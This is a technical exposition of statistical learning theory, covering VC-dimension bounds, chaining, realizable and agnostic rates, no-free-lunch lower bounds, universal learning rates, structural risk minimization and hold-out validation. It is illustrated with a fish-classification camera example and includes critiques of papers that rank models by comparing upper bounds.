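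This bound is easy to tighten somewhat. ERM needs a bound over the whole class in only one direction, for rules whose training error is below their true error, and Seldin's one-sided version of the theorem has a leading factor of 2 instead of 4. As with a finite class, plain Hoeffding covers the best rule in the class. If we split δ equally between the two bounds, the bound on the estimation error for d = 10 and 10,000 examples is 0.27 + 0.014, or about 0.28 instead of 0.54.

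### How chaining removes the logarithm

The factor ln(2em/d) is 8.6 for d = 10 and m = 10,000, which makes ε about three times as large. It arises because the union bound over labellings, as it did for the integer cut-offs, counts the same unlucky sample twice when two rules are nearly identical. *A Chaining Algorithm for Online Nonparametric Regression* (2015) explains that a plain bound over the whole class is too crude because close neighbours are correlated.

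Chaining uses this closeness. We fix the sample points and define the distance between two labellings as the share of points on which they disagree. We then choose a small set of labellings such that every labelling is within distance 1/2 of one of them, a larger set for distance 1/4, another for 1/8, and so on until the last set contains every labelling. A chain of shorter and shorter steps connects the coarsest set to any labelling, and that labelling's difference between the two batches is the sum of the changes along the chain. A step between two labellings that disagree on a share r of the points involves only those points, so the coins typically change the difference by about √(r/m) instead of √(1/m). We apply the union bound to the steps at each level separately. The steps become smaller but more numerous along the chain.

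This works because the number of labellings needed at each level does not depend on m. By a theorem of David Haussler's, a class of VC dimension d has at most

e(d + 1)(2e/r)^d

labellings that all differ from each other on at least a share r of the points. *Shallow Packings in Geometry* (2014) describes this as a generalization of the Sauer-Shelah lemma. If r is a single point out of m, all labellings count as different, and the bound is again of the order m^d. Richard Dudley had earlier proved a weaker bound, with an additional logarithm of 1/r, and that would have been enough to make chaining work.

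Constants aside, the level with distance r contributes √(d/m) times √(r ln(2e/r)) to the largest gap. For r = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 the second factor is 1.09, 0.88, 0.69 and 0.53, and the sum over all levels stays below 5, however many there are. The logarithm does come back at the finest levels, where ln(2e/r) is as large as ln m, but by then it multiplies a share of points close to zero. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every gap in the class is at most

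C √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / m ),

where the constant C depends neither on the class nor on the source.

The improvement is in the order of growth, and a large C can easily cancel it. Dudley's bound, as stated in *A Chaining Algorithm for Online Nonparametric Regression*, has a factor of 12, and passing from random signs to true errors doubles it. With Haussler's count, this bounds the average largest gap at about 0.87 for d = 10 and m = 10,000, compared with 0.27 in the table. At that constant, the formula with the logarithm gives a tighter bound for any sample anyone could collect. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) addresses this with a version of chaining designed to keep the leading constant small.

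*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy* (2025) and *AI4SLT* (2026) both carried out the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so there is little doubt about the argument itself.

### The faster rate when some rule is perfect

In the realizable case, where some rule has zero true error, ERM fails only if a rule with true error above ε makes no training mistakes. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) also uses a ghost sample and random swaps here, but failure now requires a much less likely outcome of the coin flips.

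Suppose that a rule with true error above ε makes no mistakes on the first batch. If m is at least 8/ε, then with probability at least one half it makes εm/2 or more mistakes on the second. Hold the 2m pictures fixed again and toss the coins. For every mistake to fall in the second batch, no pair can contain two of them, and each of the εm/2 or more coins has to land the right way up. That has probability at most 2^(−εm/2). The union bound over labellings and the doubling for the ghost sample give at most 2G(2m) 2^(−εm/2), and setting this equal to δ gives

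ε = (2/m) (d log2(2em/d) + log2(2/δ)).

When the best rule in the class has zero error, the bound scales as d/m up to a logarithmic factor, compared with √(d/m) in the general case. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.026 at 10,000 examples and 0.0004 at a million. These figures bound the estimation error directly, because the best rule has no error to subtract. The corresponding general-case bounds on estimation error are 0.54 and 0.066.

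The difference comes from how much an average of zeros and ones fluctuates. If a rule errs with probability p, its training error typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/m). For p near one half that is about 0.5/√m, so a rule can easily look that much better than it is by chance. For a rule with a true error of 1 per cent and 10,000 examples, the typical deviation is only 0.001, so a training error of zero would be ten such deviations below the expected value. The probability that a rule with true error ε makes no training errors falls exponentially in εm, whereas the probability of a deviation of ε when p is near one half falls exponentially in ε²m.

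Real problems usually lie somewhere in between. If the best rule has a small true error p, the estimation error is of order √(p d/m) + d/m, up to logarithmic factors. With p = 0.01, the first term is a tenth of √(d/m). A project with clean labels and a class that nearly contains the right answer therefore needs far less data than the table suggests, but p isn't known beforehand.

### What counts as an example

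So far, m has been the number of independent draws. If each fish stays in front of the camera for 20 identical pictures, the 10,000 pictures show only 500 fish, and the training error over the pictures equals the training error over the fish. The bound then holds with m = 500, which raises ε for cut-offs from 0.11 to 0.44.

The proof can't swap a single picture of one fish for a picture of another, because that would create a sequence the camera could never have taken, which changes the probabilities. It can still swap all 20 pictures of one fish for all 20 of another, but that leaves 500 coin flips instead of 10,000. The VC dimension stays the same because it doesn't depend on how the pictures were collected.

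Pictures are rarely exact copies, and when correlation fades gradually, it is harder to count the independent examples. Young (2026), in *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?*, estimated this number for land-cover maps, where a classifier labels each pixel as forest, cropland and so on. Neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same field or wood. For a square image with n pixels on each side and correlation that persists over r pixels, the effective number of independent examples is about n²/r², up to logarithmic factors.

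The upper bound comes from keeping only single pixels separated by wide gaps. If the gaps are many times as long as r, the remaining pixels are nearly independent, and Young can replace them with truly independent ones with only a small change in probability. The ordinary VC argument then applies to them. Wider gaps make the pixels closer to independent but leave fewer of them, and the best compromise is a gap of order r ln n. No method can do much better in general, because an image might consist of r by r tiles in which all pixels are identical, and such an image contains only n²/r² pieces of information.

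A scene from the Sentinel-2 satellite has 10,000 pixels on each side, which makes 100 million. With a correlation range of 20 to 50 pixels, Young's formula leaves between 40,000 and 250,000 independent examples. Put into the VC formula with d = 10 and δ = 0.05, 100 million examples would give ε = 0.004. The effective numbers give 0.06 to 0.14. (Young's own bound has additional logarithms and constants that nobody has optimized, so these figures are on the hopeful side.)

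Young also measured the effect on 43 real image tiles of about 500 by 500 pixels, from three satellite sensors and seven regions of the United States. For each tile, a classifier trained on the left third labelled most of the rest, and Young estimated how much its error rate would vary by resampling whole blocks of pixels. The test areas had between 112,000 and 158,000 pixels, but their effective sizes ranged from 11,915, for a tile of Iowa farmland with a short correlation range, down to 91, for a tile in Georgia. With 91 independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives an uncertainty of about 14 percentage points even for a single rule fixed in advance, compared with 0.4 if every pixel were independent. Because the experiment measures how precisely a test set estimates one classifier's error, it supports counting independent examples more directly than it supports the bound for a whole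 class. The effective size fell more slowly with block size than the theory predicts, with exponents between −1.6 and −1.9 instead of −2, which Young attributes to the logarithmic terms.

Ignoring the correlation also makes the error on held-out data misleading. In Young's simulations, a decision tree learned from a random half of the pixels in an artificial image and was tested on the other half. As the correlation range increased, the error on the held-out pixels fell, because each had near-copies among the training pixels that the tree had memorized. The error on freshly generated images rose. At a range of 70 pixels, the two errors differed by about 2.8 percentage points. The advantage on held-out pixels disappeared when they lay farther from the training area than the correlation range.

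## How close are the bounds to the error that learners really make?

For a class of VC dimension 10 and 10,000 independent examples, the tightened VC bound allows an estimation error of 0.28. The error that real learners make may always be much smaller. One way to find out is to look for a source on which every learner has a large estimation error, since no valid bound can be lower than the error there.

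### Ten coins that are nearly fair

Suppose a class shatters ten points, and the source draws each of them with equal probability. At each point, one of the two labels has probability 1/2 + γ, where γ is small. A separate fair coin toss for each point, made before any data arrive, decides which label that is.

The class shatters the points, so it contains the best rule, which gives each point its favoured label. That rule has a true error of 1/2 − γ. Choosing the wrong label at one point adds 2γ/10 to the error.

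With m examples, the learner sees about n = m/10 labels at each point. The labels at one point carry no information about the others, so the learner has ten separate problems, each of which is to tell from n tosses which way a coin leans. It can do no better than to go with the majority. The lean shifts the expected number of heads by γn, while chance moves the number by about √n/2, so a lean of order 1/√n is easy to miss. The most damaging choice is γ ≈ 0.375/√n, for which the majority is wrong about 23 per cent of the time. The average estimation error is then 2γ × 0.23, or about 0.17/√n. For d points instead of ten, it is

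0.17 √(d/m).

This is an average over all outcomes of the initial tosses, so at least one outcome gives a source that is at least this bad for the learner. The argument makes no assumption about how the learner works, so it also covers learners that return a rule from outside the class. In *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, Devroye and Lugosi (1995) derived lower bounds that involve both d and the error of the best rule in the class.

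No bound that covers every source can improve on the order √(d/m), but the VC bound can still be much larger than the actual error. For d = 10 and m = 10,000, the coins make an estimation error of about 0.005 unavoidable, and ERM does no worse than that on this source because it also predicts each coin's majority outcome. The VC bound is 0.28, about fifty times as large.

### No free lunch

Suppose there is no noise and a class shatters 2m points. The source draws each point with equal probability, and a coin toss made in advance fixes its label. A learner with m examples sees at most half of the points and mislabels each of the others with probability 1/2, so its true error averages at least 1/4, even though the class contains a perfect rule. For at least one labelling of the points, the learner's expected error is therefore at least 1/4. Since an error cannot exceed 1, the error under that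 labelling is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the sample.

If the class shatters 100m points, the same calculation gives an average error of at least 0.495, which is hardly better than guessing. This is the no-free-lunch theorem: for every learner and every sample size, there is a source on which the learner does badly although some rule makes no mistakes. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters 100m points for every m, so it is not PAC learnable.

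### The fundamental theorem

For yes-or-no classification, and leaving aside some technical conditions, finite VC dimension, uniform convergence and learnability are equivalent. This is the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. If d is finite, the VC inequality gives uniform convergence. ERM is then a successful agnostic learner, so the class is learnable in the agnostic sense and therefore also in the realizable one. Conversely, a class that is learnable in the realizable sense must have finite d, because if d were infinite, the no-free-lunch theorem would imply that every algorithm fails on some source.

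The theorem also has a quantitative form. The number of examples needed for an estimation error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ is, up to constant factors,

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

The upper bound comes from chaining, and the d/ε² term in the lower bound comes from the coins. The other term is there because, even for a single coin, reducing the chance of a wrong verdict to δ takes a number of tosses proportional to ln(1/δ). Hanneke and Moran (2026) point out in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* that the worst-case estimation error falls as 1/√m if d is finite and otherwise does not fall to zero.

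The bounds do not settle the constants, which account for most of the slack in practice. For VC dimension d = 10 and an estimation error of one percentage point, the VC formula gives a sample size of about 14 million examples, while the coin argument shows only that at least about 2,900 are needed.

### The logarithm that ERM can suffer

In the realizable case, the required number of examples is at least of order d/ε. Suppose one point of a shattered set of d points carries nearly all the probability, and the other d − 1 points share a probability of 8ε. A sample of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples then contains, on average, at most a quarter of these rare points. The learner has to guess on the rest, so its average error is at least 3ε. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, attributes the bound (d − 1)/(32ε) to Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant.

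The guarantee for ERM has an extra factor of ln(1/ε), which is necessary for some classes. Suppose that 1,000 kinds of object drift past the river camera, all equally common, and that none is a seabass. The class contains every rule that answers "seabass" for at most ten kinds, so its VC dimension is 10. ERM may return any rule that makes no training mistakes, including one that answers "seabass" for ten kinds missing from the sample, which has a true error of 1 per cent. After m pictures, about 1,000 × exp(−m/1,000) kinds are still missing, and this number does not drop to ten until m reaches about 4,600, which is (d/ε) ln(1/ε) for d = 10 and ε = 0.01.

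A learner can avoid the logarithm by taking a majority vote of ERM rules. If three rules are each trained on their own 1,000 pictures, each may wrongly answer "seabass" for ten kinds that its own sample missed. The majority is wrong only on kinds where at least two rules make the same mistake. If the rules choose their ten kinds at random, the vote's expected error is about 0.03 per cent.

ERM need not choose at random, though, and a stubborn tie-breaking habit could steer all three rules towards the same kinds. The proofs therefore have to limit how often two rules err together. Hans Simon found the key step. Let the first rule have true error q, and train the second on m fresh examples. About qm of those fall in the region where the first rule is wrong, and the second rule gets all of them right. Applying the usual realizable bound inside that region limits the second rule's error there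 to roughly

d ln(qm/d) / (qm).

Multiplying by q gives the probability that both rules are wrong, which is about (d/m) ln(qm/d). Since q is about (d/m) ln(m/d), the earlier factor of ln(m/d) shrinks to about ln ln(m/d). Simon repeated the step with more voters and reduced the extra factor to an extremely slowly growing function. Hanneke then removed it by training the voters on overlapping subsets of the data, chosen recursively. At each stage of the recursion, q is already of order d/m, so ln(qm/d) is a constant.

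That settled a question that had been open for decades, but the algorithm was rather complicated. Kasper Green Larsen later proved that bagging is also optimal. Bagging is a common practical method in which many rules, each trained on a random resample of the data, vote on the answer. *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) studied the simplest vote, among three ERM rules, and showed that its average error has the optimal order, which a single ERM rule provably cannot guarantee. The paper conjectured that the same holds with high probability, and *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proved it.

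The constant in their theorem is 10 million. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee falls below an error of 1 only at about 130 million examples, and it becomes tighter than the ordinary bound for ERM only at sample sizes with about two million digits. The vote probably performs far better than the proof guarantees. These theorems describe the order of growth and are not suitable for choosing a sample size.

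### Noisy labels and rare mistakes

In the agnostic case, ERM achieves the optimal order √(d/m) when a bound has to cover every source. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, showed that this is misleading when the best rule in the class has a small true error p. The lower bound for all learners is then of order √(pd/m), but every proper learner (one that always returns a rule from the class), including ERM, can be worse by a factor of √ln(1/p).

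In their construction there are about d/p points, the right answer is "yes" on all of them, and every rule in the class answers "no" on exactly d. The best rule is the one that answers "no" on the d least likely points. A proper learner has to identify these points from the sample, and with so many to choose from, some look rare by chance. A learner that can choose a rule outside the class avoids this problem by answering "yes" everywhere.

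The penalty is modest, since the factor √ln(1/p) is 2.1 when p = 0.01 and 3.0 when p = 0.0001. Hanneke and colleagues also found an algorithm that avoids this penalty unless p is very small. It looks for two nearly optimal rules that often disagree. Exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so a good share of their mistakes lies there, and the region where they agree is easier than the whole domain. The algorithm repeats this search on the region of agreement, then runs ERM separately on the easy part and the disputed part.

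### Leaving one example out

Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, closed the remaining gap with a learner that matches the lower bound, up to a constant, for every value of p. They start from leave-one-out error, which is measured by hiding the label of one training picture, predicting it from the other m − 1, repeating this for every picture, and counting the mistakes. Each hidden picture is an independent draw from the same source as the rest, so the expected share of mistakes equals the expected true error of the same procedure trained on m − 1 examples. A limit on the number of mistakes that holds for every possible data set therefore bounds the expected true error, without requiring control of the gap between training error and true error for every rule in the class.

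The simplest case is a flat boundary that separates the two labels with the widest possible margin. Let R be the largest distance of any picture from the origin, and let g be the distance from the boundary, which passes through the origin, to the nearest picture. The separating rule is a weighted sum of the training examples, with weights that add up to 1/g². Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, prove that leaving out an example causes a mistake on it only if its weight is at least 1/R², so there can be at most R²/g² such examples. If R is ten times g, leaving out each of 10,000 pictures in turn causes at most 100 mistakes, which gives an expected error of at most 1 per cent, however many numbers describe each picture.

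Raginsky and Recht identify R²/g² with the VC dimension of the corresponding class, so the bound has the optimal form d/m without a logarithm. Vapnik and Chervonenkis published the argument in their 1974 book. It requires that some boundary separate the data with a margin, and it bounds the average error over samples instead of giving a guarantee with probability 1 − δ.

Mathiasen and colleagues' analysis requires neither a margin nor clean labels. They treat the 2^m possible labellings of m images as the corners of a cube. Hiding one label leaves two candidates, the ends of an edge, and a leave-one-out learner has to choose one. The number of mistakes it makes on a given labelling is the number of edges at that corner for which it chose the other end. Each of the m × 2^(m−1) edges accounts for one mistake at one of its ends, so any learner averages m/2 mistakes per labelling, which is the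 no-free-lunch theorem again. A learner cannot lower this average, but it can move the mistakes to labellings that are far from any the class produces.

If the best rule in the class makes k mistakes on the sample, their learner makes at most k + 120√(dk) + 7,202d leave-one-out mistakes. A low average error does not rule out an occasional large one, so they average the predictions of rules trained on longer and longer portions of the data, and use fresh examples to set how large the average must be to predict "yes". The constant in the final bound is 700 million.

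### One source at a time

In all these lower bounds, the source can depend on the number of examples. The coins have a bias of order √(d/m), so they become fairer as the sample grows. In practice, the source stays the same while the data accumulate.

Cohn and Tesauro (1992), in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, measured how the error of small neural networks falls as the training sample grows. *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* describes experiments in which networks with 50 inputs and no hidden units learned one of two tasks. In the first, the inputs were zeros and ones, and the right answer was "yes" if more than half were ones. In the second, the inputs were real numbers between 0 and 1, and the right answer was "yes" if their sum exceeded 25. Both tasks involve half-spaces in 50 dimensions, whose VC dimension is 51. Cohn and Tesauro trained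 20 networks at each sample size from 40 to 500, in steps of 20, and tested each network on 2,048 new examples.

With real inputs, the error fell as 1/m and stayed within a small constant factor of one of the theoretical bounds. With binary inputs, it fell exponentially. Two harder tasks, for networks with 26 inputs and three hidden units, showed the same contrast, although the exponential fit for the binary one was less certain. All the curves lay below the bounds. The fits cover a limited range of sample sizes, and Cohn and Tesauro discarded the runs that failed to converge (between 4 and 13 per cent, depending on the task). The difference between the two kinds of input is still clear, and it shows that two problems with the same VC dimension can have learning curves of different shapes.

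In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) developed this observation into a theory for the realizable case. They call a rate universal if some learner's expected error falls at that rate on every source, with constants that may depend on the source. For any class of at least three rules, the best universal rate is exponential, 1/m or arbitrarily slow.

For cut-offs, how fast ERM's error falls depends on the distribution of sizes. Suppose that sizes and cut-offs are whole numbers. ERM makes no more mistakes once the sample contains the two sizes nearest the true cut-off, one on each side, among those the source can produce. If each has probability at least p, a sample of m sizes misses at least one of them with probability at most 2(1 − p)^m, which falls exponentially with m. If sizes are instead real numbers spread evenly over a range, there is no nearest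 size, and the interval in which the true cut-off could lie shrinks only as 1/m.

For whole numbers, the worst case over sources still falls as 1/m because the worst source changes with m. Suppose ERM errs only on one size, which has probability p, and only when the sample lacks it. The expected error is then p(1 − p)^m. For p = 0.01, it is 0.0037 at 100 examples and 0.0000004 at 1,000. But for p = 0.001, it is still 0.00037 at 1,000 examples. The PAC bound follows the largest expected error over all such sources at each m.

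A class with infinite VC dimension can even have an exponential universal rate. Suppose that every fish carries a tag, that batch k contains k different tags, and that a rule may answer "seabass" for any set of tags from a single batch. The class shatters every batch, so it is not PAC learnable. But a learner can answer "no" until it sees its first seabass, which reveals the batch, and from then on it has only finitely many tags to learn. ERM can do much worse. Even if there are no seabass, it may pick a batch with far more tags than there are pictures and answer "seabass" for every tag in it that hasn't appeared. With a suitable source, its error falls arbitrarily slowly.

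| Class | VC dimension | Worst case over sources | Best universal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number cut-offs | 1 | 1/m | exponential |
| Real cut-offs | 1 | 1/m | 1/m |
| Sets of tags from one batch | infinite | does not fall to zero | exponential |
| All rules on real-valued sizes | infinite | does not fall to zero | arbitrarily slow |

Bousquet and colleagues characterize the three cases by a game. An opponent repeatedly names a point and then picks its label, and must always leave at least one rule in the class that fits all the labels so far. With real cut-offs, the opponent can keep halving the interval that contains the cut-off forever, whatever the labels. With whole-number cut-offs, one "yes" leaves finitely many candidates, so the opponent cannot continue forever under every sequence of labels. The rate is exponential exactly when no tree of questions continues forever along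 every branch. It is arbitrarily slow exactly when there is such a tree in which the opponent names one point, then two at once, then three, and so on, and can label each group in every possible way.

None of this explains the binary networks completely. With 50 binary inputs there are finitely many rules, so the rate must eventually be exponential. However, some half-spaces differ from the majority rule on a single input pattern out of 2^50, and the simple argument for finite classes needs something like 10^15 examples to rule those out. Cohn and Tesauro saw the exponential curve with a few hundred. Statistical theories of the time predicted such curves if there is a gap between the perfect rule and the next best, but Cohn and Tesauro found no evidence of a gap.

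A project can't use the universal theory, as it can the PAC bound, to work out in advance how many pictures to label, because the theory's constants depend on the unknown source. The theory also guarantees no improvement for some classes. For every d, András Antos and Gábor Lugosi constructed classes of VC dimension d where, for any learner, some fixed source makes the expected error at least about d/(2m) at infinitely many sample sizes m.

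Hanneke and Moran extended the theory to noisy sources. Finite classes have exponential rates. An infinite class has a rate just short of exponential, a rate faster than 1/√m by a margin that depends on the source, or an arbitrarily slow rate, depending on the same two kinds of tree. The ten coins show how much fixing the source can matter. At 10,000 examples, the lean that gives the largest estimation error is 1.2 percentage points, and that error is 0.005. If the lean stays at 1.2 points while the sample grows to a million, the estimation error falls below one in a trillion, but the largest error over all leans is still 0.0005.

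## How can two classes of different capacity be compared?

Suppose the river project records 99 measurements for each picture. It could separate seabass from everything else with a flat boundary in all 99 dimensions, or with one that uses only the three most informative measurements. The first class contains the second, because a boundary in 99 dimensions can give the other 96 measurements a weight of zero. The first class has VC dimension 100 and the second has VC dimension 4, one more than the number of measurements each uses.

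When one class contains another, the best rule in the larger class is at least as good as the best rule in the smaller one, so the larger class's approximation error is no higher. However, the bound on the estimation error rises with the VC dimension d. Textbooks call this the bias-complexity trade-off. As Sterkenburg points out, the theory bounds only the estimation error. How good the best rule in a class is depends on the unknown source, and before seeing data the project can only guess at this from what it knows about fish.

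### A crossover that depends on a constant

Let the best rule in the small class have a true error of 0.12 and the best rule in the large class 0.08, and suppose that the estimation error of ERM is c√(d/m) in both. The true errors of the chosen rules are then

0.12 + 2c/√m for d = 4, and 0.08 + 10c/√m for d = 100.

The two classes have equal error when 8c/√m = 0.04, which gives m = 40,000c². The small class has the lower error with fewer examples than this, and the large class has the lower error with more. The crossover is at 40,000 examples if c = 1 and at 10,000 if c = 0.5.

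| Examples m | d = 4, c = 1 | d = 100, c = 1 | d = 4, c = 0.5 | d = 100, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.160 | 0.280 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| 10,000 | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 40,000 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| 160,000 | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.123 | 0.093 |

A project with 20,000 pictures should therefore use three numbers if c = 1 and all 99 if c = 0.5. The theory leaves c uncertain by much more than this factor of two. If c is 0.17, the value from the nearly fair coins, the crossover comes at about 1,200 pictures. If we treat the tightened VC bound with δ = 0.05 as the actual estimation error, the crossover comes at about 3.6 million.

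The constant c can also differ between the two classes, since the estimation error depends on the source as well as on d. If c is 1 for the small class and 0.5 for the large one, the crossover falls to about 5,600 pictures. If the values are swapped, it rises to about 50,600.

### Structural risk minimization

The project team doesn't know the figures 0.12 and 0.08. It can observe the training error of the rule that ERM picks from each class, but in nested classes that error never rises as the class grows, so choosing the class with the lowest training error always favours the largest. In 1974 Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed structural risk minimization (SRM), which adds a penalty for capacity to the training error and minimizes the sum.

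To derive the penalty, list the classes as H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, with VC dimensions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on. The list may be infinite. Before seeing the data, give class n a positive weight wₙ so that the weights add up to at most 1. The VC inequality allows a probability of failure δ for one class. Divide this allowance by giving class n the share wₙδ, and write

pen(n) = √( (8/m) (dₙ ln(2em/dₙ) + ln(4/(wₙδ))) ).

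By the VC inequality, the probability that some rule in class n has a gap above pen(n) is at most wₙδ. By the union bound, the probability that this happens in at least one class is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in every class has a gap no larger than its class's penalty. SRM returns the rule with the lowest sum of training error and penalty, where a rule that belongs to several classes gets the smallest of their penalties.

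The guarantee for SRM follows from the same kind of chain as the guarantee for ERM. Let s be the rule that SRM returns, from class k, and let bₙ be the best rule in class n. On a good sample,

true(s) ≤ train(s) + pen(k) ≤ train(bₙ) + pen(n) ≤ true(bₙ) + 2 pen(n).

The middle step holds because SRM minimized the sum over all rules in all classes, including bₙ. Since n was arbitrary, the inequality holds for every class at once, including the one with the smallest right-hand side. Statisticians call this an oracle inequality because an oracle who knew every class's approximation error would choose that class and get nearly the same bound by running ERM in it.

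Without the oracle, the penalty includes the extra term ln(1/wₙ). With two equally weighted classes, this term is ln 2, or 0.69. For d = 4, 40,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it raises the penalty from 0.0980 to 0.0987. For an infinite list, Sterkenburg suggests weights of 2^(−n), which make the term 0.69n. If class n contains the polynomial separators of degree n in the plane, its VC dimension is (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, so the capacity term soon becomes much larger than the weight term. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) also uses weights chosen in advance and gives a class with a smaller weight a larger penalty. A project team that strongly expects a particular class to contain a good rule can give it a large weight, provided that it does so before looking at the data.

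Dividing a class into parts can tighten or loosen the error bound, depending on the source of the data. For example, the quadratic separators in the plane have VC dimension 6, and the straight-line separators among them have VC dimension 3. (Sterkenburg gives these as 5 and 4, but the shattering arguments give 6 and 3.) Up to a common constant, the bound for ERM on all quadratic separators is √((6 + ln(1/δ))/m). For SRM with equal weights, the 6 becomes 3.69 if the best rule is a straight line and 6.69 if it is not. At δ = 0.05, SRM's bound is about 14 per cent smaller than ERM's in the first case and about 4 per cent larger in the second.

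SRM also covers some families that are too rich for ERM. The class of all polynomial separators has infinite VC dimension, so no bound on ERM's estimation error holds for every source. But the class is a union of classes with finite VC dimension, one for each degree, so the oracle inequality applies. The guarantee is weaker than PAC learning in that the number of examples it requires depends on which degree contains a good rule, so the project can't calculate that number before collecting the pictures.

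The phrase "nearly as well as the oracle" can also mislead, because the oracle inequality compares SRM with the best upper bound, not with the best choice of class. For the classes with d = 4 and d = 100, with c = 1 and a million pictures, the large class would give a true error of 0.09 and the small one 0.122. The small class has a penalty about 0.07 lower and a training error only about 0.05 higher, so SRM picks it and ends up with a true error about three percentage points higher than the large class would give. The inequality still holds, since it only guarantees a true error below about 0.17.

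*A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) explains why penalties of this type are too large. An ideal penalty would equal the gap of the rule the learner picks in each class, whereas the VC penalty bounds the largest gap in the class. Later penalties depend only on the part of the class that contains the good rules. They are closer to the ideal but still too large, and they can be hard to compute because they contain several unknown constants. According to *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017), practitioners rarely use SRM, although it is central to the theory.

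### A smaller bound does not imply a smaller error

If one class has an estimation error of at most 0.2 and another of at most 0.3, the second may still have the smaller estimation error. This is easy to forget when the bounds come from a theorem and one class has a much larger VC dimension than the other.

A small example shows how far the order can reverse. Suppose pictures have 1,000 equally common levels of brightness, and the object is a seabass exactly when the picture's brightness is among the top 504 levels. The small class contains two rules, "always seabass" and "never seabass", and has VC dimension 1. The large class contains every cut-off on brightness, in both directions, including the extreme ones that give every picture the same answer. Its VC dimension is 2, so its VC bound is larger.

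With 10,000 examples, ERM in the small class picks the worse of the two rules about 21 per cent of the time, when the sample contains more pictures without a seabass. The estimation error is 0.008 in those cases, so it averages about 0.0017. The large class contains a perfect rule, and ERM makes mistakes only if the sample lacks a brightness level next to the true cut-off. Its average estimation error is about one in ten million. The large class has the larger bound but the smaller estimation error, and its approximation error is also lower, by 0.496.

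Lower bounds allow only a limited comparison. Because the worst-case estimation error is of order √(d/m), a class with a sufficiently larger VC dimension has a larger worst-case error, but how much larger the dimension must be depends on the constants in the bounds. At a million examples, a class must have a VC dimension above roughly 18,000 before the VC bound for d = 4 and the coin argument together prove that its worst-case error is larger than that of a class with d = 4. The worst cases of two classes also usually occur on different sources, so ranking them does not rank the classes on the one source a project has.

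Sterkenburg raises this objection to a 2022 paper by Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues, who compared SRM with ERM on the union of a low-capacity and a high-capacity class. They proved upper bounds on the number of examples each method needs to pick a rule from the correct class. The bound for SRM was lower if the data came from the low-capacity class and higher if they came from the high-capacity class. They concluded that SRM slows learning in the second case. Sterkenburg replies that this conclusion may go too far, because worst-case upper bounds do not determine how fast either method learns in a given instance.

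*Press Start to Charge* (Ghahtarani, Cousineau and colleagues, 2026) takes the same step with neural networks. It studies how a utility should schedule the home charging of electric cars as drivers plug them in. The paper treats the task as a game resembling Tetris, in which each car is a block that a player moves across a grid of time slots and drops. One type of program receives the grid as an image and uses a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. The other receives a list of numbers and uses a fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

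Let T be the number of time slots. Ghahtarani and colleagues show that an upper bound on the VC dimension of the convolutional network grows like ln T, and that the corresponding expression for the fully connected network grows like T ln T. They correctly prove that the upper bound on the estimation error grows more slowly with T for the convolutional network. They then infer that the image-based design is preferable as T grows.

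The theorem supports few conclusions about the trained networks. It concerns the limit of large T, but the experiments use T = 96, with slots of 15 minutes. At that size the two expressions differ by a factor of 96, and each has an unspecified constant in front. If the constant for the convolutional network is more than 96 times the other one, the order of the bounds reverses. The theorem also assumes global pooling, which reduces the filters' output to a length that does not depend on T. But Ghahtarani and colleagues describe their trained network as having max pooling over 2 by 2 blocks followed by two linear layers, and do not mention global pooling.

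They also compare programs that choose one of three movements at a time with programs that choose one of the 96 starting slots directly. Using the Natarajan dimension, a counterpart of the VC dimension for more than two labels, they conclude that the movement program "generalizes strictly better than the vector model". This again compares two upper bounds, both vacuous at this sample size. They estimate the dimension as W ln W, where W is the number of weights. Their fully connected networks have roughly 100,000 weights, so the estimate is above a million, and the calculation uses 200 demonstration blocks. They add that the comparison holds even if the data are so dependent that they amount to a single example, but no bound of this kind could fall below 1 in that case.

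In the experiments, the image-based programs balanced the load better than the list-based ones on 100 test instances, and the programs that chose movements generally did better than those that named a slot. Ghahtarani and colleagues regard this as validating the theory, but they measured how evenly the schedules spread the load, which depends on the approximation error, the estimation error and the success of training. The image-based programs may have done better because a convolutional network can represent good schedules more easily, and Ghahtarani and colleagues suggest that the image captures spatial patterns that the list loses. Comparing training and test performance would have tested the theory more directly.

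### Holding out some of the data

The project can also compare the classes by experiment. It sets aside a random part of the labelled pictures as a validation set, runs ERM in each class on the rest, and keeps the resulting rule with the lowest error on the validation set.

The candidates do not depend on the validation pictures, so the formula for a finite class applies, with the number of candidates K in place of |H| and the number of validation pictures v in place of m. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's validation error is within

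√( ln(2K/δ) / (2v) )

of its true error, and the chosen candidate is at most twice this much worse than the best one. The capacity of the classes doesn't appear. With 4,000 validation pictures and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.023 for two candidates, 0.036 for a thousand and 0.047 for a million. The VC formula for the class with d = 100, by comparison, gives 0.39 at 40,000 pictures.

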